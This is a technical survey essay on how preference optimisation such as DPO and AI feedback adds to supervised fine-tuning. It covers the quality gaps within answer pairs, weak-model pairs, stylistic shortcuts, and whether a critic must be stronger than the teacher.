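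Zhu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the 2024 setting. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, using either ordinary or proximal SFT, and then trained each resulting model with DPO on the dataset's preference pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.2% to 17.0% after ordinary SFT and from 11.8% to 23.3% after proximal SFT. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the proximal model scored lower than the ordinary one before DPO (11.4% against 17.9%) but higher afterward (36.4% against 26.5%).

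Here the weaker starting model gained more and finished higher with preferences from GPT-4's ratings. But both stages used the same preferred answers, and ordinary SFT had already fitted the model closely to them before DPO began. The model may have had little left to learn from DPO because the pairs were familiar, even if it could still produce varied answers to new prompts. Doubling the amount of proximal SFT led to a smaller gain and a final win rate of 19.3%, which could be explained by either familiar pairs or a narrower range of answers.

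## How the quality gap within pairs sets the learning signal

A student whose answers still vary may gain little from DPO if its training pairs provide little learning signal. In the 2024 study, each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student. The information a label could add depended on how those two answers differed, and this difference could change as the student's answers became more like the teacher's.

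### Teacher answers against student answers

Suppose first that the teacher wins every comparison. The label then carries no information beyond who wrote each answer. Pan and colleagues work out what DPO does in a closely related case, in which the preferred answers stay fixed and the model in training keeps writing new rejected ones. If $\beta$ is small, every pair has nearly the same weight, and the average update is proportional to

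$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]$$

The second average is zero when the rejected answers are the model's own samples. The model's probabilities always add up to 1, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel in the average. The remaining gradient is the SFT gradient on the preferred answers, plus a weak pull towards the starting model.

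Pan and colleagues checked this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT but not preference training. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO raised the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%, while plain SFT on the same preferred answers raised it to 35.8%. With prompts from another dataset, DPO reached 19.0% and SFT reached 18.7%.

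The design of Sharma and colleagues differs in two ways. The student wrote its answers once, before DPO began, and the critic could prefer them to the teacher's. For the first update, when the student still matches the model that wrote those answers, the effect of the critic's choices is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the probability that the critic prefers the teacher's answer $y_T$ to the student's answer $y_S$ in a given pair, and let $\bar q$ be its average over all pairs. The update is proportional to

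$$\underbrace{(2\bar q-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_T)\big]}_{\text{imitation of the teacher}}+\underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q-\bar q)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_T)-\nabla\log\pi(y_S)\big)\big]}_{\text{what the labels add}}$$

If the teacher always wins, the second term disappears and DPO starts out as SFT. If the teacher wins 85% of the time, the imitation term has 70% of its full strength. Once the student matches the teacher, $\bar q$ is 0.5, the imitation term vanishes, and the critic chooses between answers that have the same average quality but still differ individually. If the quality of both answers follows the same normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average gap within a pair is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13s$. For a student that has nearly caught up, the value of the labels is therefore limited by the remaining spread in quality, which SFT may already have narrowed.

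The published scores for Mistral 7B suggest that the strict test was closer to the 85% case. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4's AlpacaEval score puts it 1.6 to 1.8 reward points ahead of the Mistral model trained on its answers, so it would win about 84% to 86% of pairs. GPT-3.5 was about 1.5 points ahead of the Mistral model trained on its answers and would win about 82%. These figures are rough because the leaderboard used full-length answers and slightly different instructions for the judge. But they are consistent with the accuracy of the PPO reward model, which was trained on the GPT-3.5 pairs and matched GPT-4's choice 84% of the time. A reward model that only recognised which model wrote each answer would have scored about 82%.

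So DPO in the strict test probably resembled further imitation of GPT-4. The study didn't report this as a finding. It is an inference from the design, and it has a weak point. The better teacher also produced a better student, so the gap between teacher and student was apparently about as wide with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5, and a shrinking gap can't by itself explain why DPO gained 14 points with one teacher and little with the other.

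If training on more of GPT-3.5's answers helped Mistral as little as it helped Llama 7B, imitation doesn't explain the 14 points either. In that case, Mistral must have learned something from the contrast between GPT-3.5's answers and the student's that it didn't learn from GPT-3.5's answers alone.

### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on pairs of answers that differ in quality can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes. They hypothesise that the quality gap within a pair gives a direction of improvement, and that preference optimisation, unlike SFT, can improve the model in that direction beyond the quality of both answers.

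In their simplest experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When the preference was reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed. The model learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, but nothing in them indicated where to stop.

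The next experiment used pairs that differed in general quality. DPO trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the preferred answers were never better than its own. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the two controls suggest that it came from the quality gap and not from DPO in general.

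The main test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The standard preference data for this model has 271,000 prompts, answers from strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B, and ratings from GPT-4o that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced every answer. They used a small model to write the chosen answer and the next smaller model in the same family to write the rejected one, without having the pairs rated. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction-following.

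| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data with GPT-4o's ratings | Several strong models | 63.0 |

The best pairs from weak models improved Tülu as much as the expensive data did. Some of that gain may be ordinary imitation, though, because a model that is weak on average can still be strong in one subject. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 doesn't show that it surpassed its data. The Llama pairs give clearer evidence that it did, because Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on grade-school mathematics, just below Tülu's 76.0, and its pairs raised Tülu to 81.5.

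Geng and colleagues repeated the recipe on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another open model. Its average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and to 54.8 with the preference data its developers had built from stronger models.

Training on GPT-4o's labels for the Qwen pairs worked about as well as always labeling the larger model's answer as better. The two methods agreed on 80.5% of the pairs, and training gave 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the rule. A critic adds little to such data if most of its labels can be predicted from which model wrote each answer.

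To measure the effect of the gap, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Tülu's gains grew with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. Training on pairs whose chosen answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave worse results than expected from their gap, presumably because that model is so much weaker than Tülu.

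Tülu's score fell when the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and the 32-billion or 14-billion model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. DPO permits this because its loss depends only on the difference between the two. Geng and colleagues suspect that the fall does most harm when both answers are much better than the student's, since training then makes good behaviour less likely. This danger was probably smaller in the 2024 study, where the rejected answers were mostly the student's own.

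These results show that strong SFT does not always prevent further gains from preference optimisation. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from strong answers, some written by people and some by GPT-4o, yet training on pairs of weak answers still added six points. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved it more than further SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues caution that Tülu's earlier training may have used up much of the benefit of SFT. But the comparison is still relevant, because the claim that strong SFT limits later gains is about models in that state.

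### The quality-gap theorem

Geng and colleagues also prove that the method works in a much simpler setting, where the effect of the student's starting quality is explicit. Each model is a vector $\theta$ that sorts inputs $x$ into two classes by the sign of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, and a true vector $\theta^*$ determines the correct classes in the same way. The inputs are random and follow a bell curve in every direction. A model's alignment $a$ is the cosine of the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$, and its accuracy is $1-\arccos(a)/\pi$. An alignment of 0.5 gives 67% accuracy, and 0.9 gives 86%.

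Two teachers label each input, and training raises the student's probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's:

1. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. The student learns only from inputs on which they disagree.
2. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along $v=\theta_c-\theta_r$, the stronger teacher's vector minus the weaker one's, with both scaled to length 1. The student therefore moves in a straight line.
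3. Alignment with the truth improves at the start if

$$\kappa=\underbrace{(a_c-a_r)(1-a_0^2)}_{\text{useful signal}}-\underbrace{a_0\,\langle u_0,v_\perp\rangle}_{\text{noise}}>0$$

Here $a_c$, $a_r$ and $a_0$ are the alignments of the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The student's vector is also scaled to length 1. The vector $u_0$ is the part of the student's vector at right angles to the truth, and $v_\perp$ is the corresponding part of $v$. Both represent errors.

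The condition follows from the rate at which the cosine changes, which is $\langle v,\theta^*\rangle-a_0\langle v,\theta_0\rangle$ for a student of length 1. The first term is the teacher gap, $a_c-a_r$. The second subtracts the contribution from the part of $v$ that only lengthens the student's vector, since length doesn't affect its classifications. Splitting $\theta_0$ and $v$ into their true and erroneous parts then gives the formula.

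Because of the factor $1-a_0^2$, the same teacher gap gives a better student a smaller useful signal. With a gap of 0.2, the signal is 0.15 for a student with an alignment of 0.5 and 0.038 for one with 0.9. The theorem's guaranteed improvement grows with $\kappa^2$, so without noise it would be about 16 times smaller for the better student. The useful signal doesn't depend on the teachers' absolute quality, so two weak teachers can help a stronger student.

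The noise term measures whether the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the term is usually small. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student has 80% accuracy and the teachers have 70% and 60%. Above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. But a better student has less signal to outweigh the noise. In their bound, raising the student's alignment from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the required number of dimensions about 50-fold. Training also has to stop in time, because a student that keeps moving along $v$ eventually learns the teachers' errors too.

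The formula also covers pairs like those in the 2024 study, where the student itself wrote the rejected answers. Setting $\theta_r=\theta_0$ simplifies it to

$$\kappa=a_c-a_0\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between teacher and student. Take a teacher with an alignment of 0.95 and a student with 0.9. If their errors are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0.855 and $\kappa$ is 0.18. If the student has copied many of the teacher's errors and $\rho$ is 0.98, $\kappa$ falls to 0.07, even though neither model's accuracy has changed. SFT on a teacher's answers is a direct way to acquire that teacher's errors. This offers a possible reason why contrasts with GPT-4 taught GPT-4's own student so little, although Geng and colleagues don't apply their theorem to this case.

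A language model is very different from a linear classifier with two possible answers, and the simplified loss has no term that keeps the student near its starting point. In the theorem, a wider teacher gap always strengthens the useful signal, but the gains in the Qwen experiments levelled off. The theorem also doesn't predict the harm from pairs of very strong answers. It shows that a ceiling-like decline can arise from the starting model's quality alone, but its numbers don't apply to Mistral or Tülu.

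### When style reveals the author

The developers of the open model Olmo 3 have since used pairs from a large and a small model alongside judged pairs. But in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found that pairs from only two models consistently did worse than judged answers from many models. Their explanation is that a student can learn to recognise the chosen answer by its style and ignore its quality.

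Take a feature $f$ that has nothing to do with quality, such as a box around the final answer. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, then a classifier that looks only at this feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big|p_f(\text{chosen})-p_f(\text{rejected})\big|$$

where $p_f$ is the share of a model's answers that have the feature. If the larger model boxes 80% of its answers and the smaller one 30%, the box alone identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. More prompts don't help, because every new pair has the same bias. The bias can also be stronger within one subject than overall, since a model may box its mathematics answers but not its essays.

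When the pairs come from many models, the response from a model that boxes its answers is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. Curci and colleagues prove that the accuracy falls to one half if the choice depends only on quality and the feature is unrelated to quality.

The 2024 study lies between these two cases, since one teacher and one student wrote every pair but a critic chose the winner. If the teacher wins a share $\bar q$ of the pairs, regardless of style, the second term in the formula is multiplied by $2\bar q-1$. If that share is 85%, the box in the example would identify the preferred answer 67.5% of the time. But there would be fewer such clues if the student had already copied GPT-4's formatting.

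Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset that contained answers from many models, labeled by a judge. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model, on this dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. When they rebuilt the dataset with answers from a single pair of models, the average change across five such pairs was a loss of 0.14 points. They also trained models from other families and tested a third kind of dataset, which used answers from nine models and no judge. In that dataset, the chosen answer always came from the model with better benchmark scores. The table gives the changes in average score on seven benchmarks.

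| Model trained | Many models, with judge | Average single pair | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Using more models helped three of the four students, as the explanation predicts. But it closed only a sixth to two fifths of the gap with the judged data, so most of that gap had another cause. The judge is an obvious candidate, although Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels added nothing to their pairs.

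Other measurements are consistent with the style explanation. In the pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The pairs from the OLMo 2 models had no such length bias but still gave poor results. For one pair of OLMo 2 models, a classifier using 11 formatting features, such as boxes, bullet points and bold text, ranked a chosen answer to a mathematics problem above a rejected one 83% of the time. For a second pair of models, it did so every time.

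During DPO, the students also learned to separate chosen from rejected answers about 27% more accurately with single-pair data, yet improved less on the benchmarks. This is consistent with a shortcut, but pairs with a wider or more consistent quality gap would also be easier to separate. Curci and colleagues didn't test for a shortcut directly by removing the stylistic features and retraining, because they considered it impractical on such a varied dataset.

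The two sets of results don't contradict each other outright, because no experiment in the later paper repeats the earlier one. Geng and colleagues succeeded with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters whose only post-training was SFT. Most of the student models in the later study were smaller or had already been through a full chat pipeline. The later study also used different generators and a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length. Its single-pair runs were very sensitive to the learning rate. The usual rates badly damaged the models, so Curci and colleagues had to extend their search to lower ones.

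Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, support the more favourable result at 8 billion parameters. They trained Qwen3-8B on responses from three model pairs, using each pair separately, with 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems as prompts. All three pairs raised its average score on four reasoning benchmarks, from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2. The same pairs raised a Tülu 3 model's average from 69.3 to between 70.2 and 74.5. The labels were noisy, since in most response pairs both final answers were right or both were wrong, and where only one was right, the larger model had written it just 66% to 67% of the time.

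Adding more sources doesn't guarantee a better signal. Sun and colleagues mixed the three datasets, which should have weakened any stylistic shortcut, but Qwen3-8B then scored 74.9, below the best single pair and almost exactly the average of the three. The Tülu model scored 72.7, slightly above its three-pair average of 72.2. Training a separate set of added weights on each pair and then merging the sets worked much better, reaching 79.3 on Qwen3-8B.

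A wide gap between two models doesn't guarantee a useful learning signal. For tasks that require web searches, Sun and colleagues paired responses from two ZeroSearch models, which had learned to search with a simulated search engine. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to the 3-billion-parameter model's lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the two models had practised on simulations of different difficulty and learned different habits, so the larger wasn't simply a better version of the smaller.

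### A wider gap or better chosen answers

Making the chosen answer better also widens the gap, so an experiment that only improves chosen answers can't show which change matters. Pan and colleagues tested the two separately, using UltraFeedback answers scored by a reward model. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model Geng and colleagues started from. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen answers raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 points when the gap was small and by 8.7 when it was large. With identical chosen answers, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, even though the gap more than tripled in one of those comparisons.

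Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO works mainly by anchoring the model to good answers. This seems to conflict with the success of weak pairs, especially as Geng and colleagues found little further gain from chosen answers better than the student's own. On AlpacaEval 2, Geng and colleagues' pairs of answers from Qwen 3B and 1.5B raised Tülu's score from 12.2% to 36.1%. Pan and colleagues' best data, which used the highest-scoring answers available, raised it from 12.7% to 36.5%.

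The two findings could be reconciled if the quality of the chosen answers matters only below some threshold. Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains when the chosen answers came from a model far weaker than the student. Many UltraFeedback answers came from 2023 models that were probably weaker than Tülu 3, so Pan and colleagues' low-quality sets may have fallen below that threshold. The quality gap has a threshold too, and even Pan and colleagues' narrow gaps may have been above it. This explanation is a guess, because neither paper rates its answers on the other's scale.

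Pan and colleagues also found that including some of the student's own answers helped. Using them as the rejected answers in 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. This fits Sharma and colleagues' choice to pair teacher answers with student answers.

Results for reasoning models are more mixed. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a model already strong in mathematics, on mathematics pairs whose rejected answers all came from the 3-billion-parameter model s1-3B. They then used increasingly strong models to write the chosen answers. A judge rated how well each step of the reasoning followed from the last on a 5-point scale, and the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Mathematics scores barely changed, but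 science and coding scores rose steadily. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model was already too good at mathematics to gain much more, which resembles the effect of $1-a_0^2$ in the theorem. However, their experiment can't separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen answers' quality, because both increased together.

They also varied whether the final answers in each pair were correct, using one 4-billion-parameter model to write both answers. Every combination improved on the starting model's 71.1% in mathematics, with results between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when a wrong answer was marked as better than a right one. Either the wrong answers contained reasoning that was useful in other ways, or about one percentage point of DPO's gain had nothing to do with which answer was better. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversed pairs made the model worse.

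Selecting pairs by their gap reduced the amount of data needed. Lee and colleagues ranked 16,500 pairs by the judge's ratings and kept the 5,000 with the widest gaps. On hard mathematics problems, DPO on these 5,000 pairs scored within 0.65 points of the 60% it achieved with the full set, so most of the remaining pairs seem to have added little.

### Pairs that differ in quality but not in values

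The two responses in a pair can differ widely in one respect and not at all in another. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the positions models take on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions at many points during training and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

SFT changed these positions early and strongly. During SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on the synthetic dataset Alpaca made the same model more supportive instead.

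Preference optimisation on UltraFeedback usually changed the positions much less. On immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.02 and lowered that of a neutral one by 0.12. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, which understates some of them. For example, SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

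Bhatia and colleagues' explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback usually take similar positions and differ mainly in length, tone or style, so the labels contain little information about values. To test this, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO raised Llama's support on immigration by 0.53 when the supporting answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards them, because the model gave that position a low probability after SFT.

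The training method still mattered when the quality gap was wide. On the same pairs, SimPO raised support by only 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. PPO moved the model further when Bhatia and colleagues weakened its KL penalty, which restricts how far the model can move during training. The penalty therefore caused part of the apparent limit on learning from preferences.

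## Whether the critic must be stronger than the teacher

GPT-4's labels helped models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's outputs but did little for models fine-tuned on GPT-4's. Sharma and colleagues therefore hypothesized that AI feedback works when the teacher is weaker than the critic. In their introduction, they go further and list this mismatch as one of two necessary conditions for the pipeline to beat SFT by a wide margin, the other being a strong enough base model. But they tested only critics that were stronger than the teacher or identical to it, not weaker critics or different models of similar strength.

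"Stronger" also covers two abilities, since a teacher has to write good answers and a critic has to recognise them. If recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, a model could give useful feedback on answers as good as its own. Sharma and colleagues suspect the reverse, citing earlier evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at tasks like labelling preferences. If they are right, a model that can do both should be used to write answers rather than judge them.

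### What a critic has to get right

Suppose a student answers a question correctly with probability $p$. A critic accepts a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. Among the accepted answers, the share that are correct is

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Accuracy after filtering is higher than $p$ whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. The critic doesn't have to be able to answer the question itself, and the teacher's quality affects the result only through the student's answers. With $p=0.6$, $a=0.8$ and $b=0.4$, filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. For a student that is already right 90% of the time, the same critic raises accuracy to 95%. If the better student's mistakes are also harder to spot, so that $b$ rises to 0.7, accuracy reaches only 91%.

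Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this improvement, which they call the generation-verification gap. For a model $f$ that writes and a model $g$ that judges, it is

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w_g]\big)-J(f)$$

where $J$ is average true quality and $f[w_g]$ is the distribution of $f$'s answers after reweighting by $g$'s scores. With exponential weights, this reweighting is the same as the formula for the best policy in preference optimisation. The gap is then the gain over the starting model that perfect training would produce.

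Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each mathematics problem from base models of many sizes. When they paired different models from the Llama 2 and Qwen2 families, the gap grew with the critic's pretraining compute and shrank with that of the student writing the answers, so stronger critics help more and stronger students gain less. But medium and large models also had positive gaps when they scored their own answers after reasoning about them. The smallest models and Llama 2 7B had almost none, however they were asked to judge.

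### When judging is easier than writing

How much a model gains from judging its own answers depends on the task. Checking a small sudoku grid takes much less work than filling it in. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of these puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own judgements added 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing, apparently because even checking a grid was too hard for them. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one point at every model size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either has the relevant fact or doesn't, so checking its answer adds little.

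Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested the models after every pass over the data. All of them learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more training, then opened again when the models trained on unrelated facts, because their ability to produce an answer declined sooner than their ability to recognise it.

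The source of the wrong answers may explain the difference. Davidson and colleagues supplied theirs from outside, while those in the trivia test came from the model doing the judging, which already finds them plausible. A different critic of equal strength might catch more of them because its knowledge would have different gaps.

Most AlpacaEval prompts ask for advice or explanation, where the quality of an answer is partly a matter of taste. Davidson and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of gap, noting that models can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to match them. This kind of gap is also the hardest to measure. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that when annotators rated two answers separately, the ratings disagreed with a direct ranking of the pair in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators.

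A critic's skill at writing answers can also help it judge them. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote its own answer, then used it as a reference for criticising two other answers. Training on the resulting labels clearly improved benchmark results.

### Models that label for themselves

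In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) ran an early test of a critic the same size as its student. They fine-tuned the smallest PaLM 2 model on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it by reinforcement learning on AI preferences. Human raters preferred the result to the SFT model 71% of the time when the critic was the largest PaLM 2, and 68% of the time when the critic was the student's size. Both figures fell to 59% after a correction for length.

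The smaller critic's labels matched human preferences 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the largest model. In 56% of pairs, it chose the same position, nearly always the second, even after Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries. They averaged its judgements over both orders, which cancels much of this bias. The reward model trained on the averaged labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the larger critic's labels.

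The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate of how much that difference should reduce the gain. In this model, a critic that picks the better answer with probability $A$ has a correlation with true quality of $\rho=\sin\big(\pi(A-\tfrac12)\big)$. The two reward models have correlations of about 0.49 and 0.69, so the smaller critic should produce about 70% of the larger one's gain at the same KL divergence. The uncorrected win rates, converted to Bradley–Terry rewards, give a figure of 84%.

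However, this experiment fits Sharma and colleagues' hypothesis better than it first appears. The "teachers" were Reddit users summarising their own posts, and raters preferred summaries from the model trained with the largest critic over the users' own 79% of the time. Even a small instruction-tuned model may have been better at judging summaries than those users were at writing them.

Lee and colleagues' second test is a more direct challenge. They used one checkpoint of the small PaLM 2 as both starting model and critic for helpful dialogue, so the critic couldn't have been stronger than the starting model. The critic scored each new answer from 1 to 10, and those scores served as rewards, with no separate reward model. Raters preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. But the original had received only general instruction tuning, with no SFT on this dialogue task, so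 it may have had easy improvements left to make.

Feedback from a weak critic can also improve a model beyond SFT and still be a poor substitute for human labels. Guo and colleagues' online model lost to the one trained offline on human preferences when the critic was only as large as the student. Lee and colleagues compared their model with the SFT model, an easier baseline to beat.

The gains from self-judging also seem to run out quickly. Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judge their own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, train on the ones they accepted, and repeat. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. Average accuracy rose, but pass@k fell for large k, perhaps because the models rejected rare correct answers they couldn't recognise and settled on wrong ones. The loop adds no new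 information, so it can worsen a model's existing blind spots.

### A small critic trained for the job

A model that writes poorly can still judge well if it is trained to do so. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) trained OPT-125M on half of a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, then used it to label the other half. They trained the larger OPT-1.3B on those labels, first by SFT on the chosen answers and then by DPO, and scored the results with a separate reward model.

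| Source of labels | Average reward of the trained OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, with a prompt and no training | 4.52 |
| People | 4.63 |

Tao and Li conclude that the critic's size matters little, and that a small specialised critic can beat GPT-4. The first conclusion is safer. Across five random splits of the data, the average was 4.81 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.67 with human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.23. The small critic was also trained on tens of thousands of human labels, so its labels partly reflected human judgement.

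Not all of OPT-125M's disagreements with human annotators were mistakes. It chose the same answer as the annotator in 60.6% of pairs, and in the rest, the separate reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher 44.3% of the time. The answers in most of these disputed pairs were similar in quality. When Tao and Li asked GPT-4 to judge each pair ten times, its majority choice received 84% of the votes where OPT-125M and the annotator agreed, but only 66% where they disagreed.

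The experiment doesn't isolate the value of preference optimisation, because the labels also determined which answers the student imitated during SFT. But it does show that a model's writing quality can be a poor guide to its value as a critic.

### When the teacher and critic are both weak

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) made both the teacher and the critic weaker than the student. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model to write answers, as the teacher, and another to choose between two answers, as the critic. They then trained the student, a larger model, with SFT on the teacher's answers, followed by several rounds of DPO in which the critic chose between the student's own answers. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions safely. The small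 models had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the students had 7 or 70 billion.

After SFT, the students were better than the small models that had taught them, but well below what they could achieve with correct answers. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made them worse. Poor labels lowered accuracy. In one mathematics setting, accuracy after a single round of DPO was 32% with all the judge's labels and 36% with only the 15% the judge was most confident about.

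Ye and colleagues then replaced the small judge with an oracle, which always picked the better answer by checking answers against the correct solution. DPO now improved both the same starting model and a model trained only on the small writer's correct answers. A better critic therefore helped even after better SFT, in line with Sharma and colleagues' hypothesis.

The researchers trace the failure to $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With oracle labels, a small $\beta$ worked best because the student had many learned errors to correct. With unreliable labels, a small $\beta$ let the student exploit the judge's mistakes, while a large $\beta$ kept it too close to the SFT model.

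Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to correct the SFT data:

1. Split the SFT data in half and train one copy of the student on each half.
2. Have each copy write new answers to the prompts it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace up to 15% of the existing answers, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
5. Retrain the original base model on the revised data, and repeat.

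This beat DPO in all four settings with small-model supervision. The gains were modest, at most about 4 points on the mathematics test with a 7-billion-parameter student and about 8 on the database test. Replacing answers without using the judge made the student worse, so the judge's choices contained useful information that DPO had not used.

However, the judge compared different kinds of answer pairs for the two methods. For DPO, both answers came from the same student, while for refinement, one usually came from the student and the other from the weaker teacher, so the quality gap was probably wider. These easier comparisons may explain some of refinement's advantage. Even so, an equally weak teacher and critic can support further improvement if the training method limits the harm from wrong labels.

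### Why people make better critics than teachers

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people under time pressure. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on workers' answers to 1,000 instructions, each written in one to two minutes. One worker, asked to explain the concept of a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. The trained model correctly described a machine-learning method, and a worker comparing the two answers chose the model's.

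That worker only needed to recognise the better explanation, not be able to write it. In this study, DPO improved on SFT, although refinement improved on SFT more. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resembled their simulations with poor answers but reliable comparisons. This supports Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that human feedback works well because people are weak teachers but stronger critics.

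People aren't perfect critics either. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that annotators agree on 73% to 77% of the summary comparisons. Workers in the refinement study accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round, perhaps because the new answers were no longer clearly better or had become harder to judge.

Costs widen the difference between people and models. Ye and colleagues gave workers 30 to 60 seconds per comparison, half the time they allowed for writing an answer. They set these limits rather than measuring how long the work takes, but at that pace a worker can write 30 to 60 answers or make 60 to 120 comparisons in an hour.

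For a model, judging answers can cost more than writing them. Lee and colleagues list GPT-4's 2023 prices as 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written. With a 50-token prompt, 300-token answers and 150 tokens of judging instructions, writing one answer costs about 2 cents. Reading two answers to label them costs 2.4 cents, or 4.8 cents if the critic sees both orders. At those prices, Sharma and colleagues were right to worry that labels could cost more than answers. Raghavendra and colleagues' GPT-4o labels were cheaper than answers, so the comparison depends on the model and the prompt.

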